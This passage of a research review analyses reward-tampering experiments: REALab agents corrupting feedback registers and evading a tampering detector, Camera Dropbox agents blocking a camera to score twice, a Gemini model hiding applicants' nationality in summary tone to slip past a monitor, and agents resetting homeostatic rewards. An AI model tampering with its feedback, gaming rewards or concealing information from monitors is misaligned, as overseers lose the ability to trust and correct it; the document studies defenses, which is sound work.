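|---|---|---|---|
| Non-embedded | True rewards it could not alter | 6% | 14.8 |
| Standard | Rewards through a register | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval Q-learning | Approval of the taken action | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled Q-learning, no correction | Approval of a separate query | 19% | 10.2 |
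| Decoupled Q-learning | Approval of a separate query | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval policy gradients | Approval of the taken action | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled policy gradients | Approval of a separate query | 6% | 13.7 |

The standard agents tampered as the theory predicts, and they largely gave up the task. Their average return was 1.0, equivalent to one small apple per episode. If the 22% of episodes without recorded tampering had been ordinary apple-gathering runs, they alone would have raised the average above 3, so most of them must have failed in some other way. The agents may not have reached the blocks in time, or may have tampered by less than the threshold.

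The standard agents' tampering rate varied by 20% across three seeds, which Uesato and colleagues attribute to the enormous observed returns from tampering. Even a rate of 58% would be almost ten times the control's, so the conclusion does not depend on the exact number. For the other agents, tampering rates varied by less than 3% between seeds and returns by less than 1 point.

Decoupled policy gradients were the clearest success. Agents trained with them crossed the threshold no more often than the control, and their true return was only about a point lower. Uesato and colleagues also trained two imitation learners on demonstrations that bypassed the registers, and these crossed the threshold in 8% of episodes. An agent with no incentive to move a block therefore seems to cross the threshold in 6% to 8% of episodes just by walking to the apples.

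Decoupled Q-learning did less well, at twice the control's rate. Uesato and colleagues suggest that the importance-sampling correction may be less effective in a neural network. Shah, in the Alignment Newsletter, thought the difference might be noise. Chance variation in a test of 5,000 episodes is only about half a percentage point, so any substantial noise would have to come from training. The six-point gap is larger than the variation Uesato and colleagues report between seeds, but two seeds are too few to measure that variation well.

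The difference could also arise because the decoupled Q-learning agents bumped into more blocks by accident. They earned about 3 points less than the control, so they may have wandered more. The direction of the errors in the feedback would help show whether this explanation is right.

The threshold of 10 may also miss some tampering by approval-based agents. The differences between their approval scores are small compared with 10, so an error of 3 or 4 could change which movement an agent learns to favour. But an agent that benefits from moving a block 4 marks usually benefits more from moving it further, so training should push most deliberate tampering over the threshold.

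### How much myopia and decoupling each contributed

Most of the fall in tampering came with the switch to myopic approval, before decoupling. For Q-learning, the tampering rate fell from 78% to 26% with that switch, then to 12% with decoupling. For policy gradients, it fell from 78% to 18%, then to 6%.

Decoupling looks more important once the control's 6% is subtracted, since no remedy for tampering incentives should be expected to remove that part. Myopic approval removed the larger amount, but it left an excess over the control of 20 percentage points for approval Q-learning and 12 for approval policy gradients. Decoupling removed 14 of the 20 points and all of the 12.

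The approval-based and decoupled agents were meant to differ only in which action the approver scores, so comparing them isolates the effect of decoupling. The standard agent differed from the approval agents both in learning from rewards and in looking ahead. Uesato and colleagues trained no agent that learned from approval with a long horizon, so the fall in tampering can only be attributed to myopia and approval together. The policy-gradient comparison also changes the algorithm from R2D2 to PPO, since they trained no PPO agent on embedded rewards.

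Approval also gives agents more information than the apples do, since it scores every movement, while most steps in Unlock Door bring no reward. This could have helped the approval agents learn the task, but it can't be the main reason for their higher returns, because the non-embedded agent earned 14.8 points from rewards alone.

Decoupled Q-learning without the correction lowered the tampering rate from 26% to 19%, and adding the correction lowered it to 12%. The uncorrected agent did much better in REALab than on the two-action problem, where it learned to tamper in most runs. The reason is unclear. Uncorrected decoupling often worked on the two-action problem if tampering was unlikely at the start of training, but that doesn't seem to explain the REALab result, because random movements there frequently displace a block.

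Under policy gradients, the true return was 13.4 without decoupling and 13.7 with it, a difference within the variation between seeds. If the approval agents had earned nothing in the additional 12% of episodes in which they tampered, their return would have been about 1.6 points below that of the decoupled agents, so they must usually have completed much of the task as well as tampering. A designer who monitored only task performance would have had little reason to suspect tampering.

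Under Q-learning, decoupling with the correction raised the return from 9.5 to 11.9, but less tampering may not fully explain the gain. If approval Q-learning had earned nothing in its tampering episodes and matched the control in the others, it would still have averaged about 11 points. Its actual return was lower, so it must also have been worse than the control at gathering apples in episodes without tampering.

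### Why myopic agents tampered only along their route

Uesato and colleagues observed that approval agents tampered if and only if they came across a register while doing the task. These agents gathered apples until they reached a register, moved a block to raise their next score, and then returned to the task.

A discount factor of zero explains this. Suppose a block is 20 steps away from the agent's route, and moving it would add 12 points to one reading. When the agent decides whether to leave the route, those points are worth 12 × 0.99²⁰, or about 9.8, if its discount factor is 0.99, but nothing if it is myopic, with a discount factor of zero. The myopic agent compares only the approval for its possible next movements, and the approver prefers movements towards the apples.

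Once the agent is beside the block, a single movement can corrupt the next reading. That movement offers a possible 12 points for a loss of perhaps a few tenths of a point in true approval, so the agent favors tampering. The approver in Unlock Door is tampering-agnostic, so it neither steers the agent around the blocks nor marks down a movement because it would corrupt the feedback.

The tampering rate of a myopic agent therefore partly measures how often its ordinary route passes a register. Uesato and colleagues warn against extrapolating from their figures, since myopia might be enough for some tasks but not for others. This matters in practice because later methods also rely on myopia. One is Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), which Lindner discussed on AXRP. MONA trains actions myopically against a person's judgement of whether they are good.

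Uesato and colleagues describe the decoupled Q-learning agent as ignoring the registers and concentrating on the apples, although it had the same opportunities to tamper. Since REALab can violate the proof's assumption about corruption, the low tampering rates are evidence that the method tolerates some departure from that assumption.

### Training against a tampering detector

Uesato and colleagues tested detecting and penalising tampering as a possibly simpler alternative to changing what the agent learns from. They trained a neural network to estimate the probability of tampering, using labelled episodes with and without tampering from standard and non-embedded agents. They then trained a standard agent with a reward penalty that grew with this estimate. If the estimate exceeded 0.5, the episode ended, so the agent could not make up for the penalty with further tampering.

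When tested on a standard agent that had not been used to train it, the detector caught every episode with tampering and ended 98% of all episodes early. When Uesato and colleagues added the detector to the training of a non-embedded agent, that agent's tampering rate fell from 6% to 2%, its return stayed high at 14.4, and the detector ended none of its episodes early. The penalty could therefore teach an agent to avoid even accidental contact without making it abandon the task.

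The standard agent trained against the detector tampered in 84% of episodes and earned an average true return of 1.2. In 46% of all episodes, it tampered without triggering the detector's cut-off, so the detector failed to stop more than half of its tampering episodes. The agent reached this result later in training than the ordinary standard agent, which tampered in 78% of episodes. The difference between the two rates means little given how much standard agents varied between seeds, but the detector clearly did not keep the agent from learning to tamper.

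The validation results were accurate for the agents they covered, but they did not predict how well the detector would work against an agent that received higher returns whenever it evaded detection. Uesato and colleagues point out that a detector that never missed tampering should be enough, but any loophole gives the agent an incentive to exploit it.

They still see two uses for detectors. One is to combine a detector with decoupled approval, so that the penalty discourages the tampering the detector finds and decoupled approval avoids encouraging the rest. They did not train this combination, though the fall from 6% to 2% in the non-embedded agent suggests that it might reduce accidental corruption. The other use is to decide whether to deploy a trained agent. This would work if the detector still found some tampering after training, as it did here, but it would fail if the agent tampered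 detectably at first and then learned to do so undetected, because the designers would see the detections stop and might conclude that the tampering had stopped too.

### Seek-Avoid and an approver that discourages tampering

The results from Seek-Avoid, the second REALab task, support the finding about standard agents but contribute little evidence about decoupling.

| Agent in Seek-Avoid | Episodes with tampering | Mean true return |
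|---|---|---|
| Non-embedded | 1% | 14.1 |
| Standard | 68% | 1.6 |
| Approval Q-learning | 1% | 10.0 |
| Decoupled Q-learning, no correction | 1% | 11.6 |
| Decoupled Q-learning | 3% | 13.4 |
| Approval policy gradients | 1% | 14.4 |
| Decoupled policy gradients | 1% | 13.7 |

The standard agent again tampered in most episodes and earned very little. Every myopic agent, including those that learned from approval of their own actions, tampered in only 1% to 3% of episodes. This left almost no tampering for decoupling to remove, so the experiment could not show an advantage for it.

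Uesato and colleagues had trained the approver in this task to avoid tampering, so the low tampering rates are not clear evidence that myopia is sufficient. They think the rates were probably low because the approver steered agents away from the blocks before they had a chance to tamper. They also mention that the approver may simply have made tampering harder to discover.

They report, without giving numbers, that tampering-agnostic approvers in Seek-Avoid often tampered, as did agents that learned from their approval. An approver in these experiments is a network that can also control the figure, so it tampers when its own preferred routes disturb the blocks. An agent that followed its advice perfectly would disturb them too, even without any incentive to corrupt its feedback. Seek-Avoid is therefore a poor place to test decoupling with an agnostic approver, unless one can distinguish that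 background disturbance from the effect of training.

In Seek-Avoid, decoupled Q-learning earned 3.4 points more than approval Q-learning, although it tampered slightly more often. The size of this gap is uncertain because approval Q-learning was the only agent there whose return varied by more than a point between seeds. If the gap is real, decoupling with the correction helps Q-learning agents do the task in some way other than preventing tampering, and the same may be true in Unlock Door.

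### Imitation through a register

Imitation learners copy a demonstrator's actions instead of pursuing a high score. Uesato and colleagues tried two methods. In offline imitation, the demonstrator chooses every action during training, and the learner adjusts its policy to make those actions more likely. The learner acts for itself only in evaluation, which can leave it unprepared for situations that its own mistakes lead to, because a competent demonstrator seldom gets into them. In DAgger, the learner chooses 90% of the actions during training and the demonstrator chooses the rest, but the learner always trains on what the demonstrator would have done.

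DAgger and offline imitation both earned 14.0 points in Unlock Door and crossed the tampering threshold in 8% of episodes when the demonstrations bypassed the registers. When the demonstrations went through a register, the return fell to roughly half for DAgger and roughly a quarter for offline imitation.

Uesato and colleagues attribute the drop largely to the way their registers encode an action. Random movement often leaves a block out of place for a whole episode. The displaced block makes the number that encodes each demonstrated action wrong but doesn't change the order of approval scores.

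Offline imitation also shows that embedded feedback can do harm without any incentive to tamper. The learner controls nothing during training, so it cannot learn to corrupt the demonstrations. Only the demonstrator's actions can move the blocks. Other encodings might avoid most of the damage, for example by spacing numbers widely so that a small displacement doesn't turn one action into another. Uesato and colleagues planned to study imitation more carefully and were especially interested in agents that can influence a demonstrator during training. Their existing results don't establish whether imitation or approval protects better.

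### The approver's dependence on secure rewards

In Unlock Door, the non-embedded agent supplied the approval and also served as the control. An agent that follows the approval perfectly will take much the same routes as the control and tamper by accident about as often, so any additional tampering is easier to attribute to the learning algorithm. The matching rates of 6% are unsurprising if decoupling works, since both agents are acting on the same preferences.

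But a designer who had the secure rewards needed to train this approver could deploy the non-embedded agent itself and would not need decoupled approval. The results don't show that a designer without secure rewards could produce a safe agent this way.

The network was also an unusually convenient approver. It could score every movement at every step on a consistent scale. Its parameters were outside the simulated world, so an agent could corrupt only the messages to and from it. A person who supplies approval is usually part of the agent's world, so the agent may be able to change the person's opinions as well as the record of them.

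Even this approver's signal was imperfect. Its scores approximate the value of an action followed by the best possible behavior (Q*), whereas the ideal signal would be the value of the action followed by the agent's own behavior (Q^π). Suppose two small apples lie beside the large one. A skilled agent can collect both and then take the large apple, but a clumsy agent is likely to touch the large apple first and end the episode, so it might do better to collect other small apples before approaching. An approver that assumes perfect play would direct the clumsy agent straight to the two apples.

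Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that approval should ideally follow Q^π, which would require the approver to revise its standards as the agent improves. They think people might find this an unnatural way to give feedback, and they leave open how much the difference matters.

### What people would have to supply

If people replaced the network, they would often have to judge actions that the agent does not take. In Unlock Door, they might have to judge whether a slight left turn would have been better than the right turn the agent just made.

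*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives an idea of how much work it takes to help people with such judgements. The researchers used a method called ReQueST to train an agent in a similar 3D world with two apples in the open and a third behind a gate. Human contractors explored the world, and a neural network learned from the recordings to predict what the agent would see after any sequence of actions. The researchers used this network to make videos of events that had never happened. Contractors watched the videos and drew a curve of how well the agent was doing at each moment, and a second network learned to predict these judgements.

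The contractors spent 160 hours on the exploration needed to produce videos of hypothetical behavior, but only 10 hours on the curves they used to judge it. They had instructions to rate the agent by its distance from the nearest apple, so an agent that maximised their ratings would have stood beside an apple without eating it. Rahtz and colleagues added a programmed bonus for eating apples to prevent this.

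When tested in a version of the world where it could fall off the edge, the agent ate two of the three apples on average. It had 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe events in training than a standard reinforcement learner. This is good evidence that people can usefully judge imagined behavior in a 3D world. But it doesn't test decoupled approval, because the agent chose its actions by planning with the two networks rather than learning from scores for randomly sampled queries.

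Another version of their world used REALab's blocks, and any contact with them counted as unsafe. The contractors were told to give negative ratings when the agent was close to a block, so, like the approver in Seek-Avoid, they were discouraging a form of tampering that the researchers had identified in advance. Their ratings also did not pass through the blocks, so this set-up does not test whether human approval would still work if it passed through a channel that the agent can corrupt.

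The number of judgements is a more basic obstacle. The decoupled agents in REALab made a query at every step for roughly 100 million steps. Rahtz and colleagues' contractors produced about 25,000 ratings in 10 hours. At that rate, 100 million ratings would take 40,000 hours, or about 20 years of full-time work for one person. The comparison is rough, since rating a moment in a video differs from scoring a query, and many of the REALab agents stopped improving early. But even a million ratings would take 400 hours for one simple task.

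Uesato and colleagues admit that their agents need far too much data for practical use, and that their comparisons between algorithms may not hold when feedback is scarce. They measured performance after training had levelled off, so the results don't reflect how slowly an agent learned. This matters particularly for decoupling, which needs more queries to average out the noise from corruption.

Uesato and colleagues are optimistic that people could supply much less feedback. They point to approval-based agents from 2018 and 2019 that learned the Atari game Bowling and simple 3D levels in Minecraft from less than 15 minutes of human feedback. These agents also trained themselves to reconstruct what they saw, so they learned a good deal about their surroundings without any feedback. Uesato and colleagues did not try this technique in REALab, and the earlier agents did not use decoupled approval.

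Supervisors could also save effort by concentrating on the decisions that matter. An imitation learner normally treats all mistakes alike, whether a harmless detour or a step that ends the episode too early. An approver can give nearly equal scores to actions that make little difference and widely separated scores to important ones, so that training prioritises the important decisions. Supervisors would then have to recognise which decisions are important, but not rank every small movement precisely.

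Uesato and colleagues expect real applications to use high-level actions, such as "go to the sensor", so one judgement could replace hundreds. But much of the protection that myopia provided in Unlock Door came from the many unrewarded steps between an agent and a distant block. High-level actions would remove those steps, so decoupling would have to prevent tampering that myopia prevented in these experiments.

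## Camera Dropbox: blocking the sensor in order to score twice

In REALab, the agents that learned from approval were also myopic, so either the approval or the myopia could explain why they tampered less. To separate these effects, an experimenter has to keep the approval fixed and vary how far ahead the agents look. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind did this in *MONA* (2025), using a gridworld called Camera Dropbox that they adapted from a toy model Stuart Armstrong published in 2015. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), trains an agent only on the score for its next step, and all the foresight comes from an overseer's judgement.

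### The rules, and two episodes

The standard grid is four-by-four and contains the agent and two boxes it can push. The bottom left corner has a hole. A camera just outside the right-hand end of the bottom row points along the row towards the hole. If the camera detects a box entering the hole, the episode ends. A box left in the bottom row blocks the camera's view, so the agent can then push the other box into the hole without ending the episode.

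The agent receives 1 point for each box in the hole and loses 0.01 for each step, and an episode lasts at most 50 steps. The designers want only one box in the hole. They grade the agent with an ideal reward that it never observes. This reward gives 1 point for the first box and subtracts 1 for each later one.

The following two episodes are worked out from these rules and do not come from the paper. Columns count from the left and rows from the bottom, so the hole is at (1, 1). Box A starts at (2, 2), box B at (3, 3) and the agent at (3, 2).

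An honest agent pushes box A one cell to the left, walks to the cell above it in two steps, and pushes it down into the hole. The camera detects the box, and the episode ends after four steps. The observed and ideal rewards are both 1 − 0.04 = 0.96.

An agent that blocks the camera needs 14 steps.

| Steps | What the agent does | Observed reward | Ideal reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Walks to the right of box B | −0.02 | −0.02 |
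| 3–4 | Pushes box B left to (1, 3) | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| 5 | Pushes box A down to (2, 1), which blocks the camera | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| 6–8 | Walks to the cell above box B | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| 9–10 | Pushes box B down into the hole, unseen | +0.98 | +0.98 |
| 11–13 | Walks to the right of box A | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| 14 | Pushes box A into the hole, which ends the episode | +0.99 | −1.01 |
| Total | | 1.86 | −0.14 |

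Blocking the camera brings no immediate reward. After ten steps this agent has collected 0.90, less than the honest agent's 0.96, and it pulls ahead only with the second box at step 14. An agent with a planning horizon of 4 to 13 steps would therefore prefer the honest route.

Farquhar and colleagues describe the environment as a model of tampering with the reward mechanism. In REALab, a displaced block changes the number that the agent receives, whereas in Camera Dropbox the agent receives the reward exactly as the reward function computes it. That function wrongly rewards every box, and the camera is the safeguard that limits the harm from this error. The agent blocks the camera and then exploits the faulty reward.

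### The objective and the theorem

An ordinary reinforcement learner in state sᵢ chooses the action a that maximises

r(sᵢ, a) + the expected sum of γʲ⁻ⁱ rⱼ over all later steps j

A MONA agent instead maximises

rᴵ(sᵢ, a) + rᴬ(sᵢ, a)

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. In decoupled approval, by contrast, the approval is the agent's only feedback.

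To simulate an overseer for Camera Dropbox, Farquhar and colleagues first computed the best policy for the ideal reward. They then calculated how much reward that policy would collect from each state, and set the approval for each action to the value of the state it leads to. In the worked example, pushing box A to the left leads to a state with a value of 0.97, because the honest route has three steps remaining. After the step penalty of 0.01, the action scores 0.96. The first step of the blocking plan takes the agent away from box A, to a state with a value of 0.95, and scores 0.94, so the MONA agent pushes box A.

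The safety argument rests on a theorem about *instrumental control incentives*. An agent has such an incentive on a quantity if a path of arrows in a causal influence diagram leads from its decision, through that quantity, to a reward that counts towards the decision. For an ordinary learner, every later reward counts and each action can affect all later states, so it has a control incentive on all later states and rewards. For a MONA agent, only the present step's rᴵ and rᴬ count, so it has an incentive to control those rewards and the state its action directly affects, but nothing later.

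MONA closely follows its diagram, unlike decoupled Q-learning without its correction. For neural networks, Farquhar and colleagues split each recorded episode into one-step episodes before the policy-gradient update, so later rewards cannot affect how earlier actions are trained.

A one-step agent can do at least as well as its overseer. If the approval is the value function of some expert policy, the MONA agent gets at least as much reward as the expert would, because it picks the best action at each step assuming the expert will take over afterwards. This is a standard way of improving a policy.

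However, "at least as much" refers to observed reward. Suppose a MONA agent has accidentally put one box in the hole with the camera blocked and is standing behind the other box, one push from the hole. The policy behind the approval would leave that box alone. Under the rules above, the MONA agent would push it in, because it would get the point immediately. MONA removes the incentive to set up such a situation, but an agent already in one can still exploit it, much as the myopic agents in REALab moved a block only when it lay on their route.

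Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge they cannot prove that a myopic agent never carries out a long exploit. Its first moves might look good for other reasons, or a model might pursue an exploit because of goals it acquired outside this training.

### Results by horizon and quality of approval

For the main gridworld experiment, Farquhar and colleagues used value iteration, which computes the best action by working backwards from the end of a planning horizon. They varied the horizon M from 1 step (MONA) to the whole episode (ordinary reinforcement learning). Value iteration is given the rules of the grid, so the results show which behavior is optimal under each objective, not whether an agent would discover the exploit.

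With accurate approval, the one-step agent pushed in a single box and did not block the camera. Blocking became more common as the horizon grew. Shah, who co-wrote *MONA*, the blog post about the paper, says in a reply to readers that the main experiments gave both kinds of agent identical feedback and differed only in how training passed rewards back to earlier actions. This comparison is therefore better evidence for myopia itself than the REALab one.

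The overseer in this experiment knew the ideal policy exactly. To simulate a worse overseer, Farquhar and colleagues added random noise to the approval values. Small errors matter to a one-step agent because the values of the right and wrong first moves in the worked example differ by only 0.02. As the noise increased, agents needed a longer horizon to do the task reliably. Even with large noise, agents with some horizons performed well without blocking the sensor.

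Agents without any approval also needed a longer horizon to do the task at all, but they blocked the camera less than agents with very noisy approval. The worked example suggests why a limited horizon can be enough to do the task without blocking. The honest route takes 4 steps and the blocking plan takes 14, so an agent with a horizon between the two can find the honest route without seeing the benefit of blocking.

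Farquhar and colleagues then changed the length of the exploit by using four translucent boxes and varying how many it took to block the camera. The more boxes the agent needed, the longer its horizon could be before blocking became attractive. On larger grids both the task and the exploit took longer, and the overall pattern stayed the same. A designer who doesn't know the shortest exploit can't calculate a safe horizon from these results, and Farquhar and colleagues recommend a conservative estimate.

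The noise was random, so it did not favor blocking over honest behavior. The experiment does not cover an overseer who makes more consistent mistakes, as a human might by believing that a box in front of the camera is harmless.

The same contrast appeared when neural networks were trained with PPO, the policy-gradient method also used in REALab. Over ten runs of each method, agents trained with ordinary PPO converged to blocking the camera, while those trained with MONA converged to pushing in one box. But approval also steers an agent's exploration, so the MONA agents might never have come across the exploit.

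To test whether a lack of exploration explained MONA's result, Farquhar and colleagues started MONA training from a policy that always blocked the camera. The agent stopped blocking and learned the intended behavior in about as many steps as an agent trained from scratch. The researchers plotted the run with the highest observed reward out of three and reported that the other two were similar. Three runs are few, but they make this explanation unlikely.

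As in REALab, the approval came from a policy that had already mastered the task, so the results don't show where a designer without such a policy would get good approval.

### Approval that depends on outcomes

Farquhar and colleagues advise overseers against letting the agent continue and checking what happens before giving approval, although this might seem to improve the approval. It would bring back the later rewards that myopia had removed.

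The paper's own gridworld can illustrate the problem. If the approval were computed from the best policy for the observed reward instead of the ideal one, the value of each state would include the second box, because that policy blocks the camera and collects both boxes. An agent looking one step ahead would follow those values and block the camera too.

The experimental evidence comes from a different environment, Loan Applications, where Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash reviews fictional loan requests in two steps. It first writes a summary that should leave out the applicant's nationality, and a monitor penalises it for any mention of nationality. The model then accepts or rejects the application from the summary alone, and receives a reward of +1 if its decision matches the label and −1 if it doesn't.

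The researchers made nationality predict the label perfectly, while the applicant's finances predicted it in 70% of cases. A model that ignores nationality can average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The ordinarily trained agent exceeded that limit with almost no penalties from the monitor. It had learned to describe the same finances more doubtfully when the applicant was English, which meant the label was "reject", than when the applicant was Welsh, which meant it was "accept". The MONA agent averaged about 0.4. Changing only the nationality in an application sharply reduced the ordinary agent's performance but did not affect the MONA agent's.

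In that comparison, a language model judged the summary without access to the decision it would lead to. Farquhar and colleagues then replaced this judgement with the result of a loan decision that a frozen model made from the summary. The MONA agent learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries, and the frozen model's decisions followed the tone. No reward passed from the second step to the first during training, but the approval for the first step already included the second step's result.

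Farquhar and colleagues rank six ways to construct approval, roughly from the safest to the least safe.

1. The overseer predicts whether the action would help if the overseer had to finish the task.
2. The overseer predicts whether it would help if the agent finished the task.
3. The overseer relies on a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market.
4. The overseer finishes the task in a simulator and scores the outcome.
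5. The agent finishes the task in a simulator.
6. The agent finishes the task in reality, which recreates ordinary reinforcement learning.

Farquhar, Lindner and Shah expect the second to be the right choice in many cases, because people can often evaluate a plan they couldn't have made or carried out. The third already carries some risk. For example, traders might notice a nationality hidden in a loan summary and correctly forecast a high reward, and the overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why. They also rule out step-by-step rewards that a designer has worked out backwards from final results.

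### What MONA leaves for decoupling

Under the theorem, a MONA agent still has an incentive to control its present approval. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this, and give the example of making a human rater believe that an action will turn out well. Uesato and colleagues found the same incentive in any myopic learner that receives approval of its own actions, and proposed decoupled approval to address it.

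An agent can act on this incentive in two ways, and decoupling helps with only one of them.

| How the agent could raise its score | MONA | Decoupled approval |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare now and collect the reward on a later step | Incentive removed | Incentive removed |
| Take an action that distorts the approval arriving on the same step | Incentive remains | Incentive removed if the distortion is the same for every query |
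| Propose an action whose description misleads the approver | Incentive remains | Incentive remains |

The answer in the first row is the same for both methods because both are myopic. The middle row covers a rater whom the agent's latest action has made more generous towards every proposal, and the last row covers a rater misled by the proposal itself.

Camera Dropbox cannot test the middle row because the approval values sit in a table outside the grid, and moving a box doesn't change them. Decoupling would have no corruption to cancel, so MONA's success shows that myopia is enough to prevent tampering that is rewarded only later.

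A designer could try to combine the methods by asking for approval of a separately sampled action. The immediate reward would still depend on the action taken, so an agent that could falsify that reward within one step would gain by doing so. Neither group tested a combination.

Farquhar and colleagues briefly discuss decoupled approval, calling approval from a frozen loan decider conceptually related to it. The two are only loosely similar, because a frozen decider separates the agent from its own later choices, whereas decoupled approval separates the action being scored from the action taken. The frozen decider's failure in Loan Applications is therefore not evidence against decoupled approval.

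The MONA paper also describes decoupled approval as similar in aim to MONA, but with stronger assumptions and more conceptual implementations. The point about assumptions is fair, because the guarantee for decoupled approval depends on a restricted form of corruption. The point about implementations is harder to accept, because Uesato and colleagues had trained neural networks with decoupled approval in a 3D world.

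The two methods also differ in what the overseer may see. Shah, asked about agents that operate computers, suggested showing the overseer the immediate result of each action to prevent simple errors, such as approving a click on the wrong link. He thought this seemed safe, and it adds little risk of long exploits, but the overseer then scores each action only after it has taken effect. If the action can change what the overseer sees, the score may already be corrupt. Decoupled approval avoids this problem because the approver scores the query without seeing any result.

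### Learned approval

The gridworld's largest practical limitation is that it assumes a perfect overseer. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, replaces that overseer with approvers that learn from data. It also gives exact figures for the original PPO comparison.

| Agent | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Intended behavior |
|---|---|---|
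| Ordinary PPO, released data | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with perfect approval, released data | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with the best learned approval, Heath's run | 0.0% | 11.9% |

Heath took the first two rows from data that the DeepMind researchers released with their code. He reran their value-iteration experiment but did not retrain these PPO agents at full length. The figures state the original result precisely and confirm that the released data match the published account, but they are not an independent measurement of that result.

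For the learned approvers, Heath trained two simple classifiers on situations and actions from sample episodes. One estimates the probability that the episode will end in the intended behavior, and the other estimates the probability that it will end in an exploit. The approval is the first estimate minus the second. In the best run, Heath also calibrated the estimates, adjusting them to better match actual frequencies.

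The resulting agent never exploited the camera, but it rarely did the task either. In about 88% of episodes, it neither put exactly one box in the hole nor collected two. Its average true return was −0.363. Scoring nothing for all 50 steps gives a return of −0.50, so the average is consistent with an agent that usually ran out of time.

Training was far too short to show whether this approval is safe. Heath's runs lasted from 768 to 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. The best run had 1,536 steps, or about 31 full-length episodes. Blocking the camera and scoring twice takes a long sequence of correct moves, and an agent that seldom pushes in one box will hardly ever push in two. Heath makes this point too, and adds that the classifiers may have been too weak to teach any coherent behavior. He also ran most configurations only once.

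An ordinary agent trained for the same 1,536 steps would be a better control than the released agent, which trained for a million. If that control also failed to exploit the camera, the 0.0% would reflect the short training and would not be evidence about the effect of the approval.

Heath proposes training the learned approvers for about a million steps, and expects that this could produce competent honest behaviour, lead the agent to exploit the camera again, or result in more of the same failure. Even this longer run would test a narrower claim than MONA's. One of Heath's classifiers learns from episodes labelled as exploits, so the approver penalises tampering that the experimenter has already identified, as the approver in REALab's Seek-Avoid task did. Farquhar and colleagues designed MONA for overseers who cannot recognise the exploit.

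## Gridworlds with an action that resets the agent's own reward signal

An agent in Camera Dropbox has to make a long series of moves in the right order to score twice. Tampering is much easier in the gridworlds of two November 2026 preprints by Chase Metoyer of Northeastern University, where a single action, available at every step, resets the internal variables that determine part of the agent's reward. Most agents with this action failed to learn their task, but it is less clear that they learned to tamper.

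Metoyer is the sole author of both preprints, and all the agents use the same learning algorithm, PPO, with almost the same settings. Metoyer wrote down predictions before training and reported the ones that failed, including 9 of the 23 hypotheses in the first preprint. Readers have no independent evidence of when the first preprint's predictions were final, but Metoyer posted the second preprint's predictions publicly before running the experiments.

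### A reward for satisfying needs

In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) used two tasks from MiniGrid, a standard collection of small gridworlds. In DoorKey, the agent picks up a key, unlocks a door and walks to a goal square. In KeyCorridor, it has to pick up a ball behind a locked door, and the instructions don't indicate where the key is (Farama Foundation, *Key Corridor*). The agent sees only a seven-by-seven patch of the grid. It receives a reward of 1 − 0.9 × t/T if it succeeds at step t of at most T, and nothing otherwise. According to *Door Key*, the Farama Foundation's official description of the task, this sparse reward makes DoorKey hard for classical reinforcement learning.

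Designers often help agents in such tasks by adding an *intrinsic reward*, such as a reward for exploring. Metoyer's is *homeostatic*, which means the agent receives it for keeping internal variables near a set point, much as eating relieves hunger. Some researchers expect rewards of this kind to be relatively safe. *Hedonic Loops and Taming RL*, a LessWrong post, argues that an agent with a bounded and easily satisfied objective has much less reason to seek power than one that maximises without limit.

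The agent has three needs: to see new views, to pick things up and to open or close doors. Each need starts at 0.5 and grows a little at every step, up to a maximum of 1. A new view lowers the first need by 0.1, while picking up an object or changing a door empties the corresponding need. The agent's *drive* D is the sum of the squares of the three needs, and its intrinsic reward is the amount by which D falls:

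rₜ = D(hₜ) − D(hₜ₊₁)

At the start D is 3 × 0.5² = 0.75, so emptying one need straight away would pay about 0.25.

MiniGrid has an action called "done" that does nothing in these tasks. In the tampering condition, Metoyer changed it to set all three needs to zero, so taking it at the start immediately gives a reward of 0.75. Metoyer classes this as tampering with the input of the reward function, like the bucket in the tomato-watering task. The function still computes the drive correctly, but from needs that the agent has reset without doing anything useful.

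The reward limits how much an agent can gain this way. Over an episode, every intermediate value of D is added once and subtracted once, so the intrinsic rewards add up to the drive at the start minus the drive at the end, and no policy can collect more than 0.75. For example, if an agent presses every 16 steps while each need grows by 1/160 per step and nothing else relieves them, each need reaches 0.1 between presses. This growth lowers the agent's total reward by 3 × 0.1² = 0.03, and the next press only adds that 0.03 back.

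The special tile in AIXIjs gave so much reward that searching for the dispenser was no longer worthwhile, but in Metoyer's tasks the agent still benefits from solving the task. Metoyer checked 200 layouts of each task and found that an agent could always earn at least 1.46 in total by pressing once or twice and then solving the task, while any episode that ended in failure earned at most 0.75. On a simplified DoorKey grid, the best policy also pressed once or twice and still reached the goal. Pressing improved its return by only 0.012 with slow-growing needs and 0.048 with faster-growing ones.

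### Task failure in DoorKey and KeyCorridor

Metoyer trained agents for two million steps with and without the reset action. A run counted as solved if the agent succeeded in at least 90% of episodes near the end of training. The DoorKey runs also varied *advantage normalisation*, a common PPO setting that rescales the learning signal within each small batch of data.

| Growth of needs per step | Normalisation | Solved with reset | Solved without reset | Late steps spent on "done", with reset | Late steps spent on "done", without reset |
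|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/160 | On | 1 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 6.1% | 0.0% |
| 1/160 | Off | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 9.6% | 8.1% |
| 1/40 | On | 1 of 20 | 11 of 20 | 27.0% | 0.0% |
| 1/40 | Off | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 18.9% | 1.9% |

Altogether, agents solved DoorKey in 2 of 80 runs with the reset action and in 71 of 80 without it. In the nine failures without it, agents gamed the reward by repeatedly picking up and dropping objects, which relieved one need while the other two stayed high. Agents solved KeyCorridor in 0 of 20 runs with the reset action and in 20 of 20 without it.

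The intrinsic reward was useful as long as the agent couldn't reset it. With normalisation on and slow-growing needs, agents with the intrinsic reward solved DoorKey in 20 of 20 runs, compared with 11 of 20 for agents with only the task reward. Adding the reset action reduced the 20 solved runs to 1, so these agents would have done better without the intrinsic reward.

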